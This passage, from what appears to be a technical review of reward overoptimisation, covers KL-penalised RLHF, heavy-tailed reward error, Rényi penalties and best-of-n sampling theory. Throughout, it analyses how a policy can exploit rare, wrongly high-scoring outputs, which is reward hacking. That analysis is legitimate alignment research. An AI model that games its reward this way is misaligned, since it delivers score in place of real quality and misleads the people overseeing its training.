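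Their result also shows that, under mild regularity conditions, an alternative distribution has finite KL divergence from a base distribution with density f exactly when −log f(x) has a finite average under the alternative. For a Pareto base, −log f(x) grows only like log x, which can have a finite average even when x does not. For an exponential base, it grows like x, so every alternative with finite divergence has a finite mean.

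### Theorem 2: light tails limit the gain

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds its mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues prove this by showing that exponential tilting is the cheapest way to raise a mean and then appealing to continuity. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, takes a more direct route through the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any policy π and any s > 0,

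E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(s·(U − E_π₀[U]))]) / s

The tail of the base distribution enters only through the logarithm on the right. For a normal score with standard deviation σ it equals s²σ²/2, and the best choice of s gives

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

With σ = 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can therefore add at most 0.55 to the mean, compared with 15 in the Pareto example, and 0.0003 nats at most 0.02. For an exponential score with mean 1, Mroueh's corresponding bound is √(2·KL) + KL, or 0.70 at 0.15 nats. For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm is infinite for every s, so the inequality gives no limit.

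Mroueh remarks that a better algorithm cannot exceed the square-root limit, and that one way around it is to use a base policy whose scores have a heavier tail. This would allow larger gains in score, but the extra gain would also be error if the heavier tail came from error.

### Theorem 3 and Corollary 1: from scores to language models

Theorem 1 concerns distributions of numbers, while RLHF adjusts a model that chooses one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to such models, provided that adding a token has a deterministic effect on the text and the score depends only on the finished text. Ordinary RLHF on single answers meets both conditions.

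The construction from Theorem 1 applies unchanged to language models that generate answers token by token. It multiplies each complete answer's base probability by one factor if the answer scores above t and by another if it does not. Answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and base distributions of answers equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. A language model can reproduce any distribution over complete texts by giving each next token its conditional probability given the text so far, and the divergences at individual tokens then add up to the divergence over whole answers.

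The conditions fail for an agent whose results depend partly on chance. The agent chooses its actions but cannot fully control their outcomes, so it cannot make a lucky outcome a million times as likely at will.

Corollary 1 combines the theorems for the case where quality V is light-tailed but errors make the score U heavy-tailed. In this case, there are policies whose average score grows without limit while their KL divergence shrinks to zero. By Theorem 2 applied to V, their average quality tends to a value no higher than the base policy's. This is called catastrophic Goodhart. Unlike the threshold results, Corollary 1 doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

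The same inequality limits how far average quality can fall. If V is standard normal, a policy within 0.0003 nats of the base policy has an average quality within about 0.02 of the base average. But if a few rare outputs are disastrous enough to give V a heavy lower tail, Theorem 1 applies to −V, and average quality can fall without limit even as the divergence approaches zero.

### Score gained per nat of surprise

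The proof of Theorem 1 turns on the ratio of t to log(1/q(t)), and the same ratio gives a practical test for a single exploit. Suppose a set of outputs has base probability q and scores S points more than the rest, and a policy produces it a share α of the time. The exploit changes the penalised objective by

α·S − β·[α·log(α/q) + (1 − α)·log((1 − α)/(1 − q))]

When α is small but far larger than q, the divergence in brackets is approximately α·log(α/q), the approximation that Kwa and colleagues use. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best share:

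α/(1 − α) = [q/(1 − q)]·exp(S/β)

The exploit makes up more than half of the outputs once S exceeds about β·log(1/q), where log(1/q) is the exploit's *surprise* under the base policy, in nats. To reach that majority, the exploit must therefore gain more than about β points per nat of surprise.

The next table shows the ratio for four distributions in their standard units. Each entry is the score that outputs of the given rarity exceed, divided by their surprise.

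| Distribution | 1 in 10³ | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 6.9 | 14 | 21 | 41 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 48 | 24,000 |

As high-scoring outputs get rarer, the reward gained per unit of KL divergence by favouring them falls if scores are normal, stays constant if they are exponential, and grows without limit if they are heavy-tailed. The penalised problem therefore has a solution for exponential scores only when β exceeds 1, and no β is large enough to prevent exploitation of heavy-tailed scores. With β = 10 and Pareto scores, exploitation starts to improve the penalised objective at about 150 points, which one output in 3.4 million exceeds.

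The test needs no assumption about the whole distribution. If a single bug awards 100 points to a one-in-a-million string, a policy that exploits it gains 7.2 points per nat of KL divergence, whether or not the other scores are normally distributed. A heavy tail amounts to an endless series of such exploits, each gaining more points per nat than the last.

### Theorem 4: light-tailed, independent error

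Theorem 4 is the favourable counterpart. The average quality of the optimal policy tends to infinity as β falls to zero if quality and error are both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. The formal statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it among the theorem's requirements elsewhere in the paper.

The published proof does not establish this. It splits the optimal policy's outputs at their median score c and obtains

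E[V] ≥ ½·E[V | U < c] + ½·E[V]

It then takes the last term to be infinite in the limit and concludes that E[V] is infinite too. But the last term is half of E[V], so the argument assumes its conclusion. Rearranging the inequality shows only that average quality is at least that of the lower-scoring half.

A simpler argument works. If V and X are independent under the base policy, with densities f and p, the tilted policy gives the pair (v, x) a density proportional to

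f(v)·p(x)·exp((v + x)/β) = [f(v)·exp(v/β)]·[p(x)·exp(x/β)]

Because the expression factorises, quality and error remain independent, and V has the same distribution as if the designers had optimised true quality with the same β. The average of V rises as β falls and tends to the maximum of V, or to infinity if V has no maximum.

The argument requires E[exp(V/β)] and E[exp(X/β)] to be finite for every β > 0, a stronger condition than light tails. Suppose V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1. Tilting raises average quality by 1/β, but the optimal policy exists only for β > 1, so average quality always rises by less than 1. Both variables are light-tailed and V is unbounded, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as written. Under threshold selection, the gain in average quality for these distributions also plateaus at 1.

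Without independence, the loss depends on how errors are spread over good and bad outputs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for it. Let π_V be the policy that tilting would produce if it used true quality. Their Proposition 3 is then equivalent to

E_π_V[V] − E_π\*[V] = −Cov_π_V(V, exp(X/β)) / E_π_V[exp(X/β)]

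Quality decreases when the worse outputs of π_V tend to have larger values of exp(X/β). The exponential gives most of the weight to the largest errors, and their share grows as β falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain why weak penalties lead to reward hacking. The formula supports their explanation only when error and quality are dependent, because under independence the covariance is zero at every β.

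### A penalty and a budget treat quality differently

The tilted policy's KL divergence is the sum of a part due to quality and a part due to independent error. At a fixed penalty coefficient β, the error increases the total divergence but does not reduce quality. If the total divergence is limited instead, the part due to error leaves less for quality.

For example, let quality V be standard normal, and suppose one output in a million, regardless of its quality, receives 100 extra points of reward by mistake. Tilting with parameter β raises average quality by 1/β but multiplies the odds of drawing such an output by exp(100/β).

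With a budget of 6.2 nats, the best policy has β of about 7.2. The exploit then makes up half of the outputs and uses nearly the whole budget, and quality rises by 0.14. Without the exploit, the same budget would raise quality by 3.5. With a penalty fixed at β = 1, the exploit makes up nearly all of the outputs and the divergence reaches 14.3 nats, but quality rises by 1, exactly as it would without the exploit.

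| Limit on optimisation | Share of outputs using the exploit | Change in quality without the exploit | With an exploit independent of quality | With an exploit of quality −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6.2 nats | 50% | +3.5 | +0.14 | −1.4 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | almost 100% | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The last column shows the results without the independence assumption. If the exploit works only on outputs of quality −3, the fixed penalty does more harm than the budget, because the exploit takes over completely under the penalty but only by half under the budget. So neither kind of limit is safer in general.

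Under the budget, quality rises less when exploiting the mistake is worth more. If the mistake is worth 10,000 points instead of 100, quality rises by only 0.0014, while under the fixed penalty it still rises by 1.

The same contrast holds for any independent, heavy-tailed error capped at some value B. For a fixed β, the gain in quality doesn't depend on B, but the tilted policy's divergence grows without limit as B rises, because the policy moves all its probability to ever larger errors. Staying within a fixed divergence budget therefore requires an ever larger β, and the gain in quality tends to zero.

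In practice, a KL penalty acts as a limit on divergence when developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues expect average quality to stay near its base value in that case, but they support this with a toy model, not a proof. In the model, an AI controls the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the score and how severely. To exploit the score more severely at the same divergence, it can exploit it less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the average score is large, exploiting less often reduces it far more than lowering quality does, so the AI lowers quality first.

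### Existence, training and bounded scores

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are one family of high-scoring policies among many. With a heavy-tailed score and a fixed β, the objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training path. They think training is more likely to increase both score and divergence, in which case quality could also improve, than to shrink the divergence to zero.

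Reinforcement learning reinforces only the answers that the policy produces, so training may never find a very rare exploit. A run that samples a million answers from something close to the base policy has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output. The exploit is much easier to reach if milder versions of it already score somewhat above average, because training can then approach it in steps.

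However, some of these policies need no search and can be run by anyone able to draw enough samples. Zhang and colleagues consider a policy that draws n samples and returns the highest-scoring one with probability c/log n, and otherwise returns one at random. For Weibull scores with shape θ below 1, the policy's mean score grows at least like (log n)^(1/θ − 1), while the information cost, an upper limit on its KL divergence, stays bounded. With shape ½ and c = 1, raising n from a thousand to a million increases the gain in score from about 8 to 15, and the divergence never exceeds 1 nat.

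The other common objection, that real scores have a maximum, holds only if the maximum is low enough to prevent large gains at small KL divergence. If the designers clip the Pareto score at 1,000, a policy can still add 15 to the mean with a KL divergence of 0.23 nats. If they clip it at 100, the equivalent policy needs about 1.7 nats. More generally, if scores lie in a range of width B, the gain is at most B·√(KL/2), which is a useful limit only when B is small.

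Clipping can also remove information that matters. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent faces heavy-tailed financial returns. If its rewards are clipped, it has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. It also matters whether designers apply a bounded function to each answer's score or to the average score. If they apply it to the average, a policy can bring the function's value close to its ceiling with a tiny share of extreme outputs. All near-optimal policies then stay close to the base policy and have similar quality to it.

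### Divergences that charge more for rare outputs

Under KL divergence, making an output a million times as likely costs only twice as much, per use, as making it a thousand times as likely. A stronger penalty would charge for the ratio itself. The *chi-squared divergence* does this:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out, the KL charge rises linearly with the log-ratio and the chi-squared charge exponentially. Both belong to the Rényi family. For an order a above 1,

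D_a(π‖π₀) = [1/(a − 1)]·log E_π₀[(π(y)/π₀(y))^a]

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). As the order a falls to 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, and as a rises to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of the two policies' probabilities. For any pair of policies, the divergence never falls as the order rises.

The KL divergence is lower for the second of the two Pareto policies in Theorem 1 than for the first, but the higher-order divergences are larger.

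| Scores made more likely | KL | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000, from 10⁻⁹ to 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Above 1,000,000, from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |

Under the Rényi divergence of order 2, a policy can no longer achieve the same gain at a lower divergence by using rarer exploits. Threshold selection, by contrast, produces the same divergence at every order, because it multiplies the probability of every output it keeps by the same factor.

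The best policy under a Rényi budget also has a different shape. Zhang and colleagues prove that, except when the budget is large enough to put all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, the solution is

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·max(U(y) − t, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

where the budget determines the threshold t. Outputs below t disappear, and the weight of the others grows as a power of their lead over t. At order 2 the weight is proportional to the lead, so an output 1,000 points above t gets 100 times the weight of an output 10 points above it. Exponential tilting with β = 10 would give it about 10⁴³ times the weight. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting the influence of extreme scores, but truncation removes only low scores. The slower growth of the weights is what restrains the high ones. As the order tends to infinity, the exponent tends to zero and the solution becomes threshold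 selection.

In the example with the exploit worth 100 points, the best policy under a chi-squared budget of 0.1 uses the exploit in about 3 outputs per 100,000 and raises quality by 0.31. That policy's KL divergence is about 0.05 nats. The best policy under a KL budget of that size uses the exploit in about 600 outputs per 100,000 and raises quality by only 0.09.

### How far Rényi divergence limits the score

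Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues gives a general cap. If the centred score is sub-Weibull with parameter θ and scale C, every policy satisfies

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_a(π‖π₀) + K]^(1/θ) + 2)

where K depends only on a and θ. For Weibull scores with shape ½, the cap grows with the square of the divergence. So a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 rules out the unlimited inflation that KL allows. The additive constants keep the bound well above zero even when the policy hasn't moved, so it proves that the gain is finite without estimating it closely. It also excludes log-normal and power-law scores, which are not sub-Weibull.

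Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, fills that gap. With b = a/(a − 1) and μ as the base mean of U,

E_π[U] − μ ≤ exp(D_a(π‖π₀)/b)·(E_π₀[|U − μ|^b])^(1/b)

The right-hand side is finite whenever the score has a finite moment of order b. At order 2 this means a finite variance, and a slightly sharper version reads

E_π[U] − μ ≤ √(Var(U)·χ²(π‖π₀))

The Pareto score with exponent 3 has variance 0.75. Raising its mean by 15 therefore requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, or an order-2 Rényi divergence of at least 5.7 nats. This bound applies to any policy, but its cap on the increase in mean score grows exponentially with the Rényi divergence instead of as a power of it.

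Heavier tails need a higher Rényi order. A power law with exponent α has a finite moment of order b only if b < α, so the Rényi order must exceed α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 for α = 3 and 3 for α = 1.5. Kruse and colleagues reach a matching result by showing that a ball of order a around a power law with exponent α contains power laws with any exponent above α·(a − 1)/a. Some of these have infinite means if a is too low.

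For log-normal and Weibull scores, any order above 1 is enough, and a much milder change to KL would also be enough. Kruse and colleagues design divergences between the two families by replacing y·log y in the definition of KL, where y is the probability ratio, with a slightly faster-growing function. For a Weibull tail of shape k, this function behaves like y·(log y)^(m/k) for large y, with m > 1. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same function, with exponent 1/θ, as a step in proving their cap. Both functions grow much more slowly than the y² of chi-squared.

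### Quality under a chi-squared limit

All of these caps apply to the score, so they prevent enormous measured gains, but a modest gain may still consist entirely of error.

Laidlaw and colleagues provide a guarantee about quality itself. Let r > 0 be the correlation between score and quality over the base policy's outputs, and let g be the gain in average score, measured in standard deviations of the score under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the gain in quality, in its own standard deviations, is at least

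(g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²) / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve this by finding the worst possible quality function with correlation r. The lower limit then becomes

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

Both bounds are positive only when g exceeds √(1 − r²)·√χ², so the newer result gives a better estimate of the worst case but doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. For a correlation of r = 0.9, the gain in score, g, must be more than about 0.44 times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The first Pareto policy has g = 17 and √χ² = 316, a ratio of 0.055, so only a correlation above 0.998 would guarantee that it improved quality.

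Laidlaw and colleagues caution that maximising their bound need not bring it above zero, but it does for single answers and a small enough budget. As long as no weight has to be cut off at zero, the best order-2 policy multiplies each output's probability by 1 + k·(U − μ) for some constant k. This makes g equal to √χ² and raises average quality by k·Cov(U, V). Any positive correlation between score and quality is therefore enough to improve quality, even if the error follows a power law, provided the score has finite variance.

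This guarantee fails for larger budgets. For example, if quality V is standard normal and the error X is independent and Pareto with exponent 3, the best policy at an order-2 divergence of 0.1 nats raises average quality by 0.24. At about 10 nats, the best policy's average score is around 60, but its average quality is only 0.1 above the base average. Quality falls back because the optimal policy at any Rényi order above 1 is a mixture of threshold selections, all with thresholds of at least t. As the budget grows, t rises and average quality tends to the same limit as under threshold selection. That limit is the base average if the heavy-tailed error is independent of quality, and possibly far below it if not.

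## Proofs about best-of-n sampling from extreme value theory

Best-of-n sampling raises an output's probability at most n-fold, however the scores are distributed, because it only returns one of n samples from the base policy. If the base policy produces an exploit with probability q, the chance of drawing it at least once in n tries is at most n·q. By contrast, a policy can make one output millions of times as likely and still have a small KL divergence from the base policy.

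### The rank of the selected answer

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, and describe each answer by its quantile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. The quantiles of random answers are uniform between 0 and 1. All n of them fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the quantile of the best one has density

n·u^(n−1)

The base policy has density 1 at every quantile, so this expression is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of answers at quantile u. This factor reaches n only at u = 1. With n = 64, the top 1% of the base policy's scores account for 47% of the selected answers.

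The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n under the density above,

KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.17 nats for n = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the formula by comparing best-of-n to keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, which has a divergence of log n nats. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality started to fall.

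Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and each score identifies one answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for language models, which have finitely many outputs. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n samples. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)·δ, which is 0.008 nats for n = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

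### Why the n-fold cap matters

If an exploit has base probability 10⁻⁶ and the highest score, best-of-64 returns it at most 0.0064% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy, 3.17 nats, could produce it about 27% of the time, roughly 4,000 times as often. Higher-order Rényi divergences clearly distinguish the two policies.

| Policy | Share of outputs using the exploit | KL | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
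|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 0.0064% | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.16 |
| Policy that favours only the exploit | 27% | 3.17 | 11.2 | 12.5 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post, recommends capping the largest probability ratio as a remedy for heavy-tailed error. It compares this cap to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016 to limit the damage from an imperfect proxy even if an adversary chooses the proxy's errors. Best-of-n has a guarantee of this kind because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as the base policy does. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most n times the base policy's. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million answers, best-of-64 causes one at most 64 times in a million. The guarantee weakens as n grows, and with a million samples, best-of-n would select the exploit in the example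 63% of the time.

### How fast the highest score grows

The next table gives the expected gain in score over a single draw, in standard deviations of the base policy's scores.

| Score distribution | Growth of the maximum | n = 64 (3.2 nats) | n = 1,000 (5.9 nats) | n = 1,000,000 (12.8 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(2·log n) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | log n | 3.7 | 6.5 | 13 |
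| Weibull, shape ½ | (log n)² | 4.9 | 12 | 46 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | n^(1/3) | 4.5 | 14 | 155 |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of n standard normal scores stays below √(2·log n) and approaches it as n grows. At n = 64, the bound is 2.9 and the expected maximum is 2.3.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* mentions earlier arguments that best-of-n is almost optimal in its trade-off between score and KL divergence. This is about right for normally distributed scores, since no policy within 3.17 nats can gain more than 2.5 standard deviations, but it is badly wrong for heavy-tailed scores. With the Pareto score, best-of-n needs about 1,800 samples and 6.5 nats to gain 15 points, while favouring very rare outputs achieves the same gain with 0.15 nats or less. This inefficiency protects best-of-n from the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for KL.

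Mroueh bounds the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Combined with the inequality that relates gains in score to chi-squared divergence, this bound implies that best-of-n raises the average of any score with finite variance by at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations. For n = 64 the limit is 5.6, not far above the values in the heavy-tailed rows of the table.

Zhang and colleagues obtain much slower growth by assuming sub-Weibull scores. Their Lemma 2.1 shows that in the heavy-tailed range, θ < 1, the expected maximum of n such variables grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Weibull variables attain this rate, so the exponent cannot be improved. Theorem 5.3 applies to best-of-n their general cap on the gain in average score, which depends on Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of any order of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n, so the cap also grows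 like (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards, unlike training with a KL penalty.

The theorem correctly limits the average score at any given n, but it does not involve true quality V, so the score can grow slowly without any improvement in quality. Suppose quality is bounded and the error is an independent Weibull variable with shape ½, which meets the theorem's conditions. As n increases, the average score grows without limit, like (log n)², while the gain in quality shrinks towards zero, roughly as Var(V)/(2·log n). This is catastrophic Goodhart in the limit, and it results from drawing more samples rather than from exploiting a loophole in KL.

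Power-law errors bring quality back to the base average faster. Gui and colleagues show that with a tail exponent ν, the winning score grows like n^(1/ν) and the remaining advantage in quality falls in proportion. In their example, which has equal numbers of good and bad answers and Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, the share of selected answers that are good peaks at n = 11, then falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000. The best n depends mostly on the tail exponent, and is 5 with 1 degree of freedom and 22 to 24 with 5. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly changes the best n but lowers the peak.

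### Best-of-n depends only on ranks

Let Q(u) be the average quality of the base policy's answers at score quantile u. Weighting Q by the density of the selected answer's rank gives the average quality under best-of-n, written Vₙ:

Vₙ = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking of the answers by score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves every selection unchanged, so the shape of the score distribution has no effect of its own. For example, exponentiating normal scores makes them log-normal and therefore heavy-tailed. The KL-penalised objective then no longer has a maximum, but best-of-n returns the same answers as before.

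Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so some remedies don't affect it. Squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a smooth increasing function limits what a KL-penalised policy can gain, but best-of-n still picks the same answer. Hard clipping does affect best-of-n, because it creates ties among the top answers, and best-of-n then chooses among them at random.

This is consistent with the results in which the tail of the error determines how good high-scoring answers are. Those results assume that the score is quality plus independent error, in which case the error's tail determines how Q behaves near u = 1. A transformation of the scores usually destroys the independence and changes the tail of the error, but leaves Q unchanged. Best-of-n performance therefore depends on how true quality varies with rank among the top answers, which cannot be inferred from a heavy-tailed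 score distribution.

### From the shape of Q to the effect of more samples

An extra sample matters only if it beats the current best. For that change to cross a given quantile u, the first n answers must all lie below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new one above it, which has probability 1 − u. The extra sample therefore changes average quality by

Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ = ∫ uⁿ·(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight uⁿ·(1 − u) is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the expected gain from adding a hundredth sample (n = 99) depends mainly on how the quantile function Q changes around the 99th percentile.

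Gui and colleagues derive a *shape-transfer theorem* from this identity. As n increases, Vₙ changes direction at most as many times as Q does as u increases. If Q never falls, more samples never reduce average quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does Vₙ, and the first n at which another sample doesn't raise average quality is the best n overall.

When Q has a single peak, the change in average quality as n grows is a gain from the rising part of Q minus a loss from the falling part. The weights uⁿ shift towards the higher quantiles, where Q falls, so once the loss exceeds the gain, it remains larger for every greater n. For curves with several peaks, Gui and colleagues adapt the proof of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by counting sign changes in its coefficients.

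The theorem also holds for sampling without replacement from a fixed pool of answers, as in most experiments. Any turn in a measured best-of-n curve must therefore match a turn in the pool's ranking. But a curve averaged over prompts can have more than one peak even if each prompt's curve has only one, because easy prompts may peak early and hard ones late.

How large n must be before a fault shows depends on how far up the ranking it lies. The *invisible tails* lemma compares two reward models whose Q curves differ only in the top fraction δ of answers. If quality ranges over an interval of width B, their results under best-of-n differ by at most

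B·(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ B·n·δ

This is the width B times the chance that at least one of the n samples lands in the top fraction δ. It is much smaller than B when n is far below 1/δ and close to B when n is far above 1/δ.

For example, let Q(u) = u, so that quality rises steadily with rank, except that answers in the top fraction δ have quality 0.2.

| n | No defect | Defect in the top 1% | Defect in the top 0.01% |
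|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

When n reaches 1/δ, the defect has cancelled the whole benefit of selection. The decline starts well before that, at n = 11 for the larger defect and about n = 110 for the smaller one. By then, an ordinary extra sample adds so little that even a slight risk of hitting the defect outweighs the gain. The best n may therefore be much smaller than 1/δ.

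The lemma also limits what any test can establish about larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that for every best-of-n curve measured up to some largest n, another reward model exists whose curve is almost identical over that range but later returns to its own base average. A curve that is still rising at n = 256 is therefore weak evidence of what happens at n = 10,000. Rare heavy-tailed errors can cause this late return. If one answer in a million receives a wildly wrong score, these errors change average quality at n = 1,000 by at most a thousandth of the range of quality.

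### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

For problems with a right answer, Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-n by comparing the maximum score among correct answers with the maximum among incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the first is higher. If the base policy is correct with probability p, then n samples contain about n·p correct answers and n·(1 − p) incorrect ones.

Extreme value theory approximates each maximum by a typical value plus random variation of a known shape. Let gₙ be the typical maximum for correct answers minus that for incorrect answers, divided by the spread of the incorrect maximum. If the spreads of the two maxima stay in a fixed ratio as n grows, three outcomes are possible:

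- If gₙ tends to infinity, accuracy tends to 1.
- If gₙ tends to minus infinity, accuracy tends to 0.
- If gₙ tends to a finite value, accuracy settles at a level between 0 and 1.

The full theorem also covers cases in which one spread grows faster than the other, as happens when two power laws have different exponents. As n grows, the selected answer then almost always comes from the class with the heavier tail. If correct answers have the heavier tail, accuracy tends to 1 even though the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed.

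When both classes have normal scores, the probability that the selected sample comes from the class with the larger standard deviation approaches 1 as n grows, and the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. Accuracy converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1 only if the two distributions are identical, so Yano and colleagues expect this to be very rare in practice. It is much less unusual for other tails. Two power laws with the same exponent α always produce such a limit, with odds of success equal to the base odds multiplied by the ratio of the two scales raised to the power α.

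The direction of the curve at small n depends on something else. Going from one sample to two changes accuracy by

p·(1 − p)·(2·P(correct answer outscores incorrect answer) − 1)

so the second sample helps exactly when the reward model ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. Combining the start with the limit gives four patterns. The last column of the table states when each occurs for normal scores, where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers.

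| From one sample to two | As n grows without limit | Typical curve | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | 1 | steady improvement | μc > μw, σc ≥ σw |
| Accuracy falls | 1 | dip, then recovery | μc < μw, σc > σw |
| Accuracy rises | 0 | improvement, then decline | μc > μw, σc < σw |
| Accuracy falls | 0 | steady decline | μc < μw, σc ≤ σw |

The accuracy curve's start and limit do not generally rule out extra changes of direction in between, but they do when scores are normally distributed. In that case, the log-odds that an answer is correct are a quadratic function of its score, so Q changes direction at most once. By the shape-transfer theorem, the accuracy curve also changes direction at most once.

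Even when the accuracy of best-of-n sampling tends to 1 as n grows, an imperfect reward model slows the improvement. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct, so it shrinks exponentially. If the reward model's scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct answers than incorrect ones, the chance of failure shrinks only like a power of n. If the spreads are equal and only the means differ, it shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

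### The turning point

The third pattern in the table is overoptimisation. To estimate where it sets in, Yano and colleagues ask when the two maxima are equal, using √(2·log n) for the growth of a normal maximum:

μc + σc·√(2·log n) = μw + σw·√(2·log n)

Solving for n gives

n\* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2·(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n\* = exp(5.56), or about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead, n\* is about 270,000, and if they differ by 0.4, it is 23. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change the estimate of n\* by orders of magnitude.

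Yano and colleagues call n\* a leading-order crossover, not the n with the highest accuracy, and the two can be far apart. Suppose half the base policy's answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then n\* is about 260. Integrating over the exact distributions shows that accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 16 and falls to 64% by n = 260. It drops below the base rate of 50% only after more than 3,000 samples. The estimate n\* is too early because √(2·log n) overstates both maxima at moderate n. Using n\* as a stopping rule here would therefore mean drawing far more samples than is best, though selection would still be better than random.

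This example has no heavy tails, since the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed. The reward model scores the correct answer higher in 73% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Overoptimisation occurs because the scores of incorrect answers vary more, so error is not independent of quality.

A KL penalty is vulnerable to the same pair of distributions. Exponential tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

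exp((μc − μw)/β + (σc² − σw²)/(2β²))

As β falls, accuracy rises to 67% at β = 0.69, returns to 50% at β = 0.345, and then tends to zero. Light-tailed scores therefore do not prevent overoptimisation under either method.

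## Measured score distributions of reward models

The proofs don't establish how quickly a reward model's scores thin out at the top, but researchers can measure this by sampling texts and scoring them. Studies from 2024 to 2026 have found no clear case of a heavy upper tail in reward model scores for text written by language models. However, their samples are small compared with a training run, and they measure scores, whereas most of the theorems concern errors.

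### Two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They ran each model on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from a more realistic base policy. To generate these texts, they had Llama 7B-chat continue from five random tokens, sampling from its unaltered probabilities.

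The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text also looked light-tailed by every test. The histogram leaned to the left, the normal Q-Q plot was nearly straight, the exponential Q-Q plot bent downwards, and the Hill plot never levelled off. Llama was prompted with five random tokens instead of a user's request, so its text only loosely resembles the answers that RLHF optimises.

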